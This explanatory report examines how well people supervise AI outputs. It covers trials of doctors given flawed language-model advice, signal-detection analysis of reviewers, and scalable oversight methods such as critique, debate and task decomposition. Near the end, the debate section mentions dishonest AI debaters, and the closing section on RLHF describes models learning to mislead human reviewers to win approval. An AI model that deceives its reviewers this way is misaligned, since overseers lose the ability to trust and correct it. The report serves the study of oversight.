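| Study 2, without ChatGPT | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

In the first study, participants using ChatGPT scored about 3.5 points higher than 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI for earlier research. In the second, ChatGPT raised scores by about 3.6 points. But ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people using it. Participants also had trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In both studies, the AUROC of their confidence ratings was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

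The second study does not fully support the title of Aalto University's news article about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. People without ChatGPT overestimated their scores by just as much, and their confidence ratings were about as uninformative (0.61). ChatGPT seems to have raised both scores and estimates without changing the gap between them.

The finding about literacy is weaker still. People who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two studies, so self-rated understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimates. The correlations for critical appraisal and practical application were smaller, and only one of the four was statistically significant. Self-rated technical understanding was almost unrelated to actual scores.

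Such a small correlation between two self-judgements does not show that AI literacy causes overconfidence, although Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". People who rate themselves generously on a questionnaire are likely to be generous when they guess their score. Fernandes and colleagues did not give the SNAIL to the group without ChatGPT, so they could not check whether the same link appears without AI. Their results do show that a person's belief that they understand AI is no sign that they will judge AI-assisted work well, which is reason enough for a hospital not to choose its supervisors by self-rating.

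### Doctors trained to use a language model

A course has the advantage that researchers know who has taken it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), has led three randomised trials with doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the earliest study, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Of the 60 doctors who took part, 58 finished. According to LUMS, they had completed 20 hours of training, including how to recognise AI errors. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose up to six written cases. One group could use GPT-4o as well as conventional resources, and the other had conventional resources only. Experts scored the diagnoses that each doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

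Doctors with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and doctors without it averaged 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. The two groups took about the same time per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Those doctors still beat the model alone in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and contextual details that the model seems to have missed.

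Every doctor in the trial had training in critical evaluation, so the 27.5-point difference measures the effect of access to the model on trained doctors. LUMS concludes that access to AI tools is not enough and that this training is essential, which may be true, but the trial did not test it.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an older trial in which training played no part, gave GPT-4 to some of 50 American doctors and found no significant benefit. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it. The much larger benefit in Pakistan can't be attributed to training alone, because doctors there scored only 43% without a model and so had far more room to improve, and the two trials also used different models.

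### Trained doctors and flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) reports the trial that bears most directly on supervision. Qazi's team ran it between June and August 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The doctors diagnosed six cases in 75 minutes and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to a summary in *NEJM Clinician*.

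Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and doctors given partly flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' preferred diagnosis was accurate in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the errors affected only those cases, the difference on them would have to average about 28 points.

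The exact size depends partly on the marking scheme. The scheme on MedPath gave 18 points for the most accurate final diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative, and 1 for each correct finding for or against a diagnosis. An earlier plan, in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave only 2 points for the best final diagnosis. A doctor who settles on the wrong disease therefore loses much more under the MedPath scheme.

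Both groups had taken the course, so the trial compares good advice with bad and does not show whether literacy training works. That depends on how untrained doctors would have done. The course halved the damage if they would have lost 28 points, but achieved nothing if they would have lost 14. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also notes that the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective.

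To find out, researchers would need four groups of doctors, with trained and untrained doctors each split between sound and flawed advice. They would then subtract the trained doctors' loss from flawed advice from the untrained doctors' loss. The result would carry the statistical uncertainty of both losses, so matching the precision of the original comparison would require 44 doctors per group instead of 22, or 176 in all.

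Another gap in the design affects how to interpret the 14-point difference. The doctors in the comparison group had sound advice on all six cases. A doctor in the other group who spotted all three inserted errors and ignored the faulty advice would still have had sound advice on only three. In the earlier trial, access to GPT-4o raised scores by 27.5 points a case. Losing that much on three of the six cases would lower a doctor's average by 13.75 points, almost exactly the difference the researchers found.

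This may be a coincidence, since the two trials had different participants and their scores are not strictly comparable. It also does not prove that the doctors noticed the errors, because the scores might look much the same if they had noticed none. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice misled the doctors or they merely lacked good advice. It does show that 20 hours of training were not enough to keep results steady when the quality of the advice fell.

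Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the trial on different grounds. They argue that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source, so the lower scores are not necessarily evidence of special deference to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment that supports them, in which researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. Diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

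The objection seems right that "automation bias" may be the wrong name, since a trial of automation bias in the strict sense would need a group that received the same errors from a colleague. It matters less in practice, because a wrong dose harms the patient whether the doctor trusts machines too much or trusts advice in general. If anything, the objection weakens the case for literacy training. A course on the weaknesses of language models might correct excessive faith in machines, but it is less likely to correct a general habit of accepting confident advice on hard cases, which presumably extends to advice from colleagues.

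### A warning about the case at hand

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) next tested an addition to the training. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors in both groups. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating and a coloured light.

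The rating was the average confidence of three language models from different families. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah (2026), the light was red if this average fell below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it reached that level but stayed under 100%, and green only at 100%, with a caution even then. Doctors with the display scored 7.6 points higher than doctors without it. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be anything from slight to large.

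These doctors already knew that language models make mistakes. The display added information about the recommendation in front of them. The test accuracy is the same for every case, so only the light can single out a bad recommendation. The doctors saw both together, so the trial does not show which one helped, but the light is more likely to have helped.

The display may work less well outside the trial. A researcher had written the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no reason for other models to make them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, perhaps because a case resembles a more common disease, the other models may make it too, and the light may stay green. Some doctors may also have deferred to the light instead of reconsidering the case, and a higher score does not show which they did.

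### Evidence in favour of literacy

Surveys link AI literacy to better habits. Hossain questioned 382 undergraduates at an American university about how they use language models for writing, and sorted them into four types. About 34% were "strategic" users, who use AI deliberately and evaluate what it produces, and 4.5% were "dependent". AI literacy predicted which type a student belonged to, but how heavily students relied on AI depended more on how useful and easy to use they believed it was than on their AI literacy. Some students described moving from dependent to strategic use as they learned more.

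This fits the idea that literacy changes how people use AI more than how much they use it. But the survey relied on students' descriptions of themselves, with no observation of whether they checked anything. Students who describe themselves as critical in answer to one question may well do so in answer to another. Strategic users also scored lowest on the survey's measures of success. Hossain attributes this to questions that asked what students had achieved with AI, which penalised those who had left it out of their work.

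Tully, Longoni and Appel reported in 2025 that people with lower AI literacy tend to be more receptive to AI because they are more inclined to see it as magical. If so, teaching people how the systems work should remove one bad reason for using them. This is consistent with the overconfidence that Fernandes and colleagues found, because a literate person might use AI less often and still overrate its output.

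Experiments that change what people believe about AI come closer to testing a course. In one of the more encouraging results, Dreyfuss and Raux found that people divided the work better when the AI was presented as a "black box". A course could teach the same lesson, that the system is not a kind of person, although the experiment changed only the presentation and included no teaching.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved overall, most among students who had started badly. It rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups said the AI had influenced them more than did students whose accuracy did not change, so they noticed its influence but apparently could not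 tell whether it was good or bad. The abstract describes no group that skipped the lecture, so it is unknown whether more students would have got worse without it.

Motivation may matter as much as knowledge. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, while those who could ask for its advice, which was always wrong, declined 3%.

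In a later experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants ten cents for each right answer, deducted ten cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this before every question. Among people with access to AI, correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, refusals rose from 2% to 8%, and requests for advice fell. People with neither AI nor payment got 28% right, so the incentives closed only a small part of the gap, but they did change behaviour without teaching participants anything new about AI.

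These film questions would make a good test of literacy. Someone who knows that language models learn largely from text could guess that a model is likely to invent an answer about a minor visual detail that few people have written about. The guess would hold better for some models than others. Several leading models often answered the easier questions correctly, though all of them failed the hardest, which asked what vehicle a character drives. Researchers could explain the reasoning to half of the participants in an experiment and see whether those participants went back to saying "I don't know".

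### General caution and cheap checks

A course can make people more suspicious of AI without making them better at finding its errors. Suppose that 10 of 100 draft letters are faulty, and a doctor queries 5 of the faulty letters and 10 of the 90 sound ones. After a course, the doctor is more suspicious of every letter but no better at telling faulty letters from sound ones. In the simplest model of signal detection, if the doctor now queries 8 of the faulty letters, they will also query about 32 of the sound ones. The doctor catches three more errors but makes about 22 more needless queries.

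Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how long a query takes and what harm it can do. If the doctor only has to compare the dose in the letter with the dose in the prescription, 22 extra queries take a few minutes and do no harm. Looking up a citation is similarly quick and harmless. General literacy is useful here because people who have it know which kinds of claim to check, and the check shows whether the claim is correct. A literate supervisor also has reason to ask whether the supplier has changed the model, and to treat a benchmark score as an average that does not guarantee the next letter is correct.

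Other outputs are hard to check. Sánchez hypothesizes that this may be why AI has helped doctors more reliably in detection tasks, such as finding polyps during a colonoscopy, than in open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a spot marked on an image by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trials with trained doctors did not test this hypothesis, but it would explain why doctors who had spent 20 hours learning about language models could still do worse when the advice was wrong. The course could teach them to check the diagnosis, but they needed enough medical knowledge to do it.

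## Subject expertise and spotting wrong outputs

Medical knowledge helps a doctor decide whether to sign or reject a draft letter, but it does not guarantee that the letters will contain fewer errors after the doctor's check than before. That also depends on how many letters were wrong to begin with and how often the doctor mistakenly changes one that was right.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

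Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether something, in this case an error, is present when the evidence is unclear. Rejecting a wrong letter is a hit, signing one is a miss, and rejecting a sound letter is a false alarm.

A doctor's sensitivity is their ability to tell wrong letters from sound ones. Their decision threshold is how much evidence of an error they require before rejecting a letter. The doctor who came back from a literacy course more suspicious of every letter had lowered the threshold without becoming more sensitive. The usual measure of sensitivity is

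*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of wrong letters rejected, *F* is the share of sound letters rejected, and *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who rejects letters at random has a *d′* of 0.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. A recruiter checking rankings for unfairness also has a sensitivity and a threshold, but somebody must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one no flagged ranking can be counted as a hit.

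Suppose that 20 of 1,000 letters are wrong, and that the doctor rejects 70% of the wrong letters and 5% of the sound ones:

| | Doctor rejects | Doctor signs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong letters | 14 (hits) | 6 (misses) |
| 980 sound letters | 49 (false alarms) | 931 |

If the doctor corrects the errors in all 14 hits but replaces a right answer with a wrong one in each of the 49 false alarms, the number of wrong letters rises from 20 to 55. The doctor's *d′* of about 2.2 is far better than chance, but errors still increase because the doctor judges 94.5% of the letters correctly, while the program was right 98% of the time.

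To reduce the number of errors while still catching 14 wrong letters, the doctor would have to reject fewer than 14 sound ones, a false-alarm rate below 1.4%. That requires a *d′* of about 2.7. A doctor whose *d′* stays at 2.2 could instead raise the threshold for rejecting a letter, but this would help little. At the best threshold, the doctor would reject about five wrong letters and two sound ones, leaving about 17 errors.

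It would help much more if the doctor looked up each prescription before changing it. After 63 look-ups, only the six missed errors would remain.

The doctor's contribution also depends on how often the program is wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 letters were wrong, the same doctor would catch 140, spoil 40 correct ones and cut the errors to 100. If fewer than about 1 in 15 letters were wrong, a doctor with these hit and false-alarm rates would add more errors than they removed, though this count treats every error as equally harmful.

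### What expertise improves

Expertise mainly improves people's ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. In *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018) asked 37 undergraduates and 19 pathologists to pick out cancerous blood cells in photographs. The pathologists were generally better at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. But both groups became less cautious under time pressure, and both were more inclined to answer "cancer" when a red dot appeared before the image, although they knew that the dot was right only 65% of the time. Expertise did little to reduce the influence of the dot, which resembles a crude AI warning.

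Thresholds also shift when errors are rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which people searched images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. When targets became rarer, the share that people missed rose from 10% to as much as 30–40%, mostly because people required more evidence before reporting one. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, though expertise may weaken it. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, specialists who received feedback shifted their thresholds less than novices did when the share of images showing cancerous cells fell from half to a fifth.

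As an AI system improves, its supervisor may find a smaller share of the errors that remain. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports a similar result from an experiment in which a mock AI system drew boxes around possible targets. People accepted boxes around the wrong item more often when the boxes were more accurate overall.

This need not be laziness, since a doctor in the letters example who wanted as few errors as possible would catch only five of the 20. But a high threshold is a mistake when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

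### The mammography experiment

In the best-known experiment on experts and wrong AI suggestions, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists placed 50 mammograms in BI-RADS categories, the standard grades for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

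| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. This makes good supervisors hard to identify from their average results. If 2% of suggestions were wrong and the rates in the table held, the very experienced group would be right 81.6% of the time overall and the inexperienced group 78.5%. A hospital could easily miss a three-point gap, or decide that it did not justify a senior radiologist's salary.

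The experiment does not show how often AI suggestions mislead radiologists in practice. As Sánchez points out, the suggestions did not come from a working AI system, the error rate of 12 in 40 was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Radiologists might be more careful with real patients, or they might trust a system more if it was wrong only once in 200 images. The table also has no column for unaided reading, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists.

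An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews did include unaided reading. Ten British screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. This study is also small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

The much larger Swedish MASAI trial suggests the opposite. It randomised more than 100,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%, with no increase in cancers diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists may still have missed some of the cancers that the system missed, but if so, the extra cancers it helped them find more than made up for the loss.

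### Doctors checking a language model

Experts can fail by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The 46 physicians in the study, nearly all past residency, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer with citations to medical sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

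The important cases are those in which one party was right and the other wrong:

| First answers | Decisions | Physician chose well | Physician chose badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right | 171 | 110 took the advice (64%) | 61 did not take it (36%) |
| Physician right, model wrong | 48 | 31 kept their answer (65%) | 17 gave it up (35%) |

The physicians made the two mistakes at about the same rate. They gained overall because the model was right in most of these disagreements. These counts imply that the model alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians using it did about five percentage points worse than if they had always accepted its answer.

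Physicians who were right when the model was wrong usually kept their answer unless a citation seemed to support the model. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to do so, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, and a physician whom the model had already half persuaded may have judged its sources generously. It was still reasonable to give the citations weight, because the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others.

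### Fluent explanations

Explanations can help a supervisor tell right answers from wrong ones only if explanations of wrong answers look worse. A language model can usually write a plausible explanation for either. If the supervisor cannot tell them apart, the explanations make every answer seem more acceptable, and the supervisor becomes less likely to reject any answer, right or wrong.

This seems to have happened to the 623 laypeople in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), who judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. When the AI system was right, seeing its prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and seeing the prediction with a language model's explanation raised it by 13.4. When the system was wrong, the prediction alone lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points, and the prediction with an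 explanation lowered it by 21.1.

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph, and found that wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy. In an interview with Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), Xu says that an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. That is plausible, but the physicians' result is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because they got only 11.5% of the diagnoses right without AI, so wrong predictions could not lower their accuracy much.

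A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task avoids part of this problem. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI system was right. But someone who ignored the system and could not diagnose the few cases it got wrong would also count as deferential.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI. Those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation scored 5.0 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

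Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors, but their figures give this only limited support. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), though the advantage of showing the reasoning over showing the plain diagnosis remained after a statistical adjustment for that difference. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw the plain diagnosis, so the reasoning apparently did not make them better at rejecting errors. Radiologists were clearly worse at rejecting errors when they saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, adopting the top entry in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

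### Judging before seeing the answer

A doctor who has read "5 mg" in a draft letter will find it hard to work out the dose independently. If the doctor notes the dose before opening the draft, they can easily see any disagreement and know which letters to check more closely.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this to help. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, consider rules that combine a person's answer with a machine's according to how confident each is. They show that no such rule can beat the better of the two once the overlap between their errors passes a certain limit. They compare this to two radiologists who trained at the same institution and share its blind spots. A doctor who reads the AI system's answer first is likely to adopt some of its errors, which increases the overlap.

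The experimental evidence for judging first is weaker. Xu and colleagues found that, among physicians who received language model explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI system's answer came first. But once everyone had seen both the image and the AI's answer, accuracy was about the same in either order. Judging first also takes more time, because the doctor has to do the work that the program was meant to save. A hospital might reasonably ask for it only on the items that matter most, such as the drug and the dose.

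Buçinca and colleagues tried this and two related measures: showing advice only on request and making people wait for it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that these measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did.

### Misjudging one's own skill

In an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 249 people worked on logic problems with AI advice. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the advice too little. A tutorial that showed and explained participants' mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate. Those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately, but those who had underestimated themselves did worse than before, possibly because they learned that they were better than they had thought and concluded that they were better than the AI.

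Self-assessment therefore seems to affect the threshold in both directions. An overconfident doctor rejects sound letters, and an underconfident one signs wrong letters despite noticing something odd. Telling doctors how accurate they are will not make them better at seeing errors, and it may not improve their thresholds unless they also learn how accurate the program is on the same kind of case. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study would have needed both figures to know that the model was right in 171 of the 219 cases where only the physician or only the model was right.

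### People and AI compared with the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, meaning the averages differed by 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

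The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI system did, the combination performed worse than the AI system alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 69%.

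People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the system. The system's accuracy probably matters too, because a more accurate system gives people fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule by mistake.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis showed no overall effect when restricted to studies from 2022–23, which might have been a sign of improvement. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI that covers 420 papers, again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI system alone, so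 the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

In the 2024 analysis, explanations from AI systems made no significant difference, but in the update, people gained more from systems that gave them. The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may differ from the others in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both of the update's findings as ideas to test.

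### Whether experts should step back

Experts should apparently stop checking an AI system that is more accurate than they are if their checks make its outputs worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes a careful version of this argument. On decision tasks with verifiable answers, where AI is already stronger, human involvement has repeatedly made results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration.

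The argument is right on its own terms. If doctors' changes increase the number of wrong letters from 20 to 55, the hospital should stop doctors from changing letters on a hunch. The principle that a human must have the last word does not justify letting them continue, because a doctor's signature does not help the patients who receive the 35 additional wrong letters.

A better reply is that supervision protects more than average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their conclusion holds only for the kinds of performance that researchers measured. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts oversight as effective when it prevents or reduces harm, promotes fairness, and makes decisions better and more accountable. Errors also differ in severity. In the example, the doctor removes 14 errors and introduces 49, so the check still reduces total harm if the removed errors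 are on average more than 3.5 times as harmful as the introduced ones. That could easily be true if the doctor catches overdoses and introduces clumsy wording, but it needs measuring, since a doctor who wrongly changes a dose can also do serious harm.

Accuracy measurements and expert review can both miss unfair outputs. Sánchez describes a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. It predicted costs accurately, but American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. Measuring its average accuracy at predicting costs would never have revealed the problem, and neither would a doctor looking at one patient at a time. Researchers found it by analysing the records of 49,618 patients. The case supports supervising the system as a whole, but gives little support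 for letting experts overrule single outputs.

An expert can therefore step back from some decisions without giving up supervision. A doctor can overrule the program with little risk of a false alarm when there is a specific conflict, such as a dose in the letter that differs from the prescription. Getting a second opinion is safer than making a correction if the doctor only disagrees with a judgement that the program usually gets right. The doctor also has to keep reading some of the letters, because the program's better record comes from past cases and may not hold for a new model or a new ward. This assumes that an expert who looks closely can recognise a wrong answer, which is not true of all the work people now give to AI systems.

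## Judging work beyond the supervisor's own ability

The consultant who corrects a dose could have written the whole letter. But people also ask AI systems for work they could not do themselves, such as a program to merge two patient databases in a department where nobody writes code. Reading the program closely will not help a doctor who cannot read code. Whether the doctor can still supervise the work depends mainly on whether checking it takes less ability than producing it.

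### Four ways to check work

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if an AI system produced a list of 300 names, anyone with access to the data could easily use a computer to check all 44,850 pairs, without knowing how the system found the list.

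For most work, though, a quick test covers only part of what matters. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect these bugs because the bugs seldom cause the kinds of failure the tools look for. The database program might run smoothly and still give two patients with the same name and birthday a single record. Someone who knows this can happen has to write the test for it.

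| Way of checking | Example | What the reviewer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Quick test | A nurses' rota that must satisfy written rules | Whether the rules cover everything that matters |
| Formal proof checker | A mathematical theorem | Whether the formal statement matches the intended one |
| Argument | A diagnosis with reasons for and against | Whether the reasons hold and support the conclusion |
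| Later results | A proposal for a research project | Whether the project is likely to succeed, before anyone can know |

One piece of work may need several of these checks. A test can show that the database program kept every record, but the supervisor has to judge from arguments, and eventually from experience, whether the next programmer can maintain the program.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Researchers have developed these methods mostly for work that people must judge by argument.

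### AI critique

In the simplest method, one model produces the work, a second model, the critic, lists alleged faults and their locations, and a person checks each one before accepting or rejecting the work. This helps because confirming a fault usually takes less skill than finding it. A doctor would not discover from the code that a patient database program drops hyphenated surnames, but could confirm it by running the program on one patient with such a name.

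*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of paid human programmers in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone, but reported fewer nonexistent ones.

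The humans in that experiment mostly removed false alarms, which takes some programming skill. A doctor without that skill could not tell a real bug from an imaginary one unless the critic also demonstrated the bug, for example by showing a patient record go missing.

A critic is probably more useful if it points the supervisor to the evidence and leaves the verdict open. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain et al., 2025), people checked facts with the help of an AI assistant. They relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

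### Debate

A supervisor who cannot tell whether the critic is right might want to hear the other side. In a debate, two copies of a model defend different answers to the same question. Each makes an opening argument, then they reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds. A human judge who knows less than either debater then chooses an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), in the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The honest debater only has to point out the weakest step in a false argument, and the judge only has to assess that step.

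In the first experiments with people, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that arguments for both sides did not help people answer hard questions about texts they had too little time to read. Later experiments with longer exchanges had better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help.

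Most of these judges could have answered the questions if they had read the story, so they lacked information rather than ability. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, software also confirmed which of the debaters' quotations came from the text. A doctor judging a debate about computer code may lack the ability to read the program even with all of it on the screen. Kenton and colleagues tested this distinction in 2024 with weaker language models as judges. Debate clearly beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when both had the same information.

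*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on more ordinary disagreements. People judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change after hearing either two AI advisers on opposite sides or only one. Debate improved their accuracy by up to about ten percentage points over the single adviser. The judges had existing beliefs to overcome, as a supervisor often will.

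Debate also faces a theoretical objection, which Barnes and Christiano raised in 2020. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater can then say only that the conclusion is wrong, and the judge has no weak step to examine.

A judge needs some subject expertise, though less than doing the work requires. The judge has to be able to follow a single step of the argument, ask for the evidence behind it, and notice when a debater has left an objection unanswered. In a debate about a diagnosis, the judge must know enough medicine to understand what a raised potassium level implies, but not enough to have thought of the diagnosis.

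### Splitting a task into checkable parts

Another approach is to divide the work until each part is small enough for a person to judge. Wu and colleagues at OpenAI did this with whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At each stage, people could compare a summary with the text it was based on, without having read the novel. The final summaries were mostly sensible, but they matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of the books. A reviewer who sees only chapter 2 has no reason to insist on keeping a seemingly minor detail, even if it explains the ending.

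Small errors also add up. If a piece of work has 50 parts, and each has a 1% chance of containing a fault the reviewer misses, the chance of at least one missed fault is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

Whoever divides the work needs a good deal of expertise, even though the reviewers of the parts may need little, because the division has to ensure that if every part is right, the whole is right too. For the database program, one reviewer could check that it reads the old records correctly and another that it writes the new ones correctly. But if nobody is assigned to check how it matches patients between the two, both reviewers can approve their parts of a program that mixes up patients.

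### Training on human approval

All of these methods become harder to rely on if developers train a model to win the reviewer's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. The researchers gave people a few minutes per item to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems, before and after RLHF.

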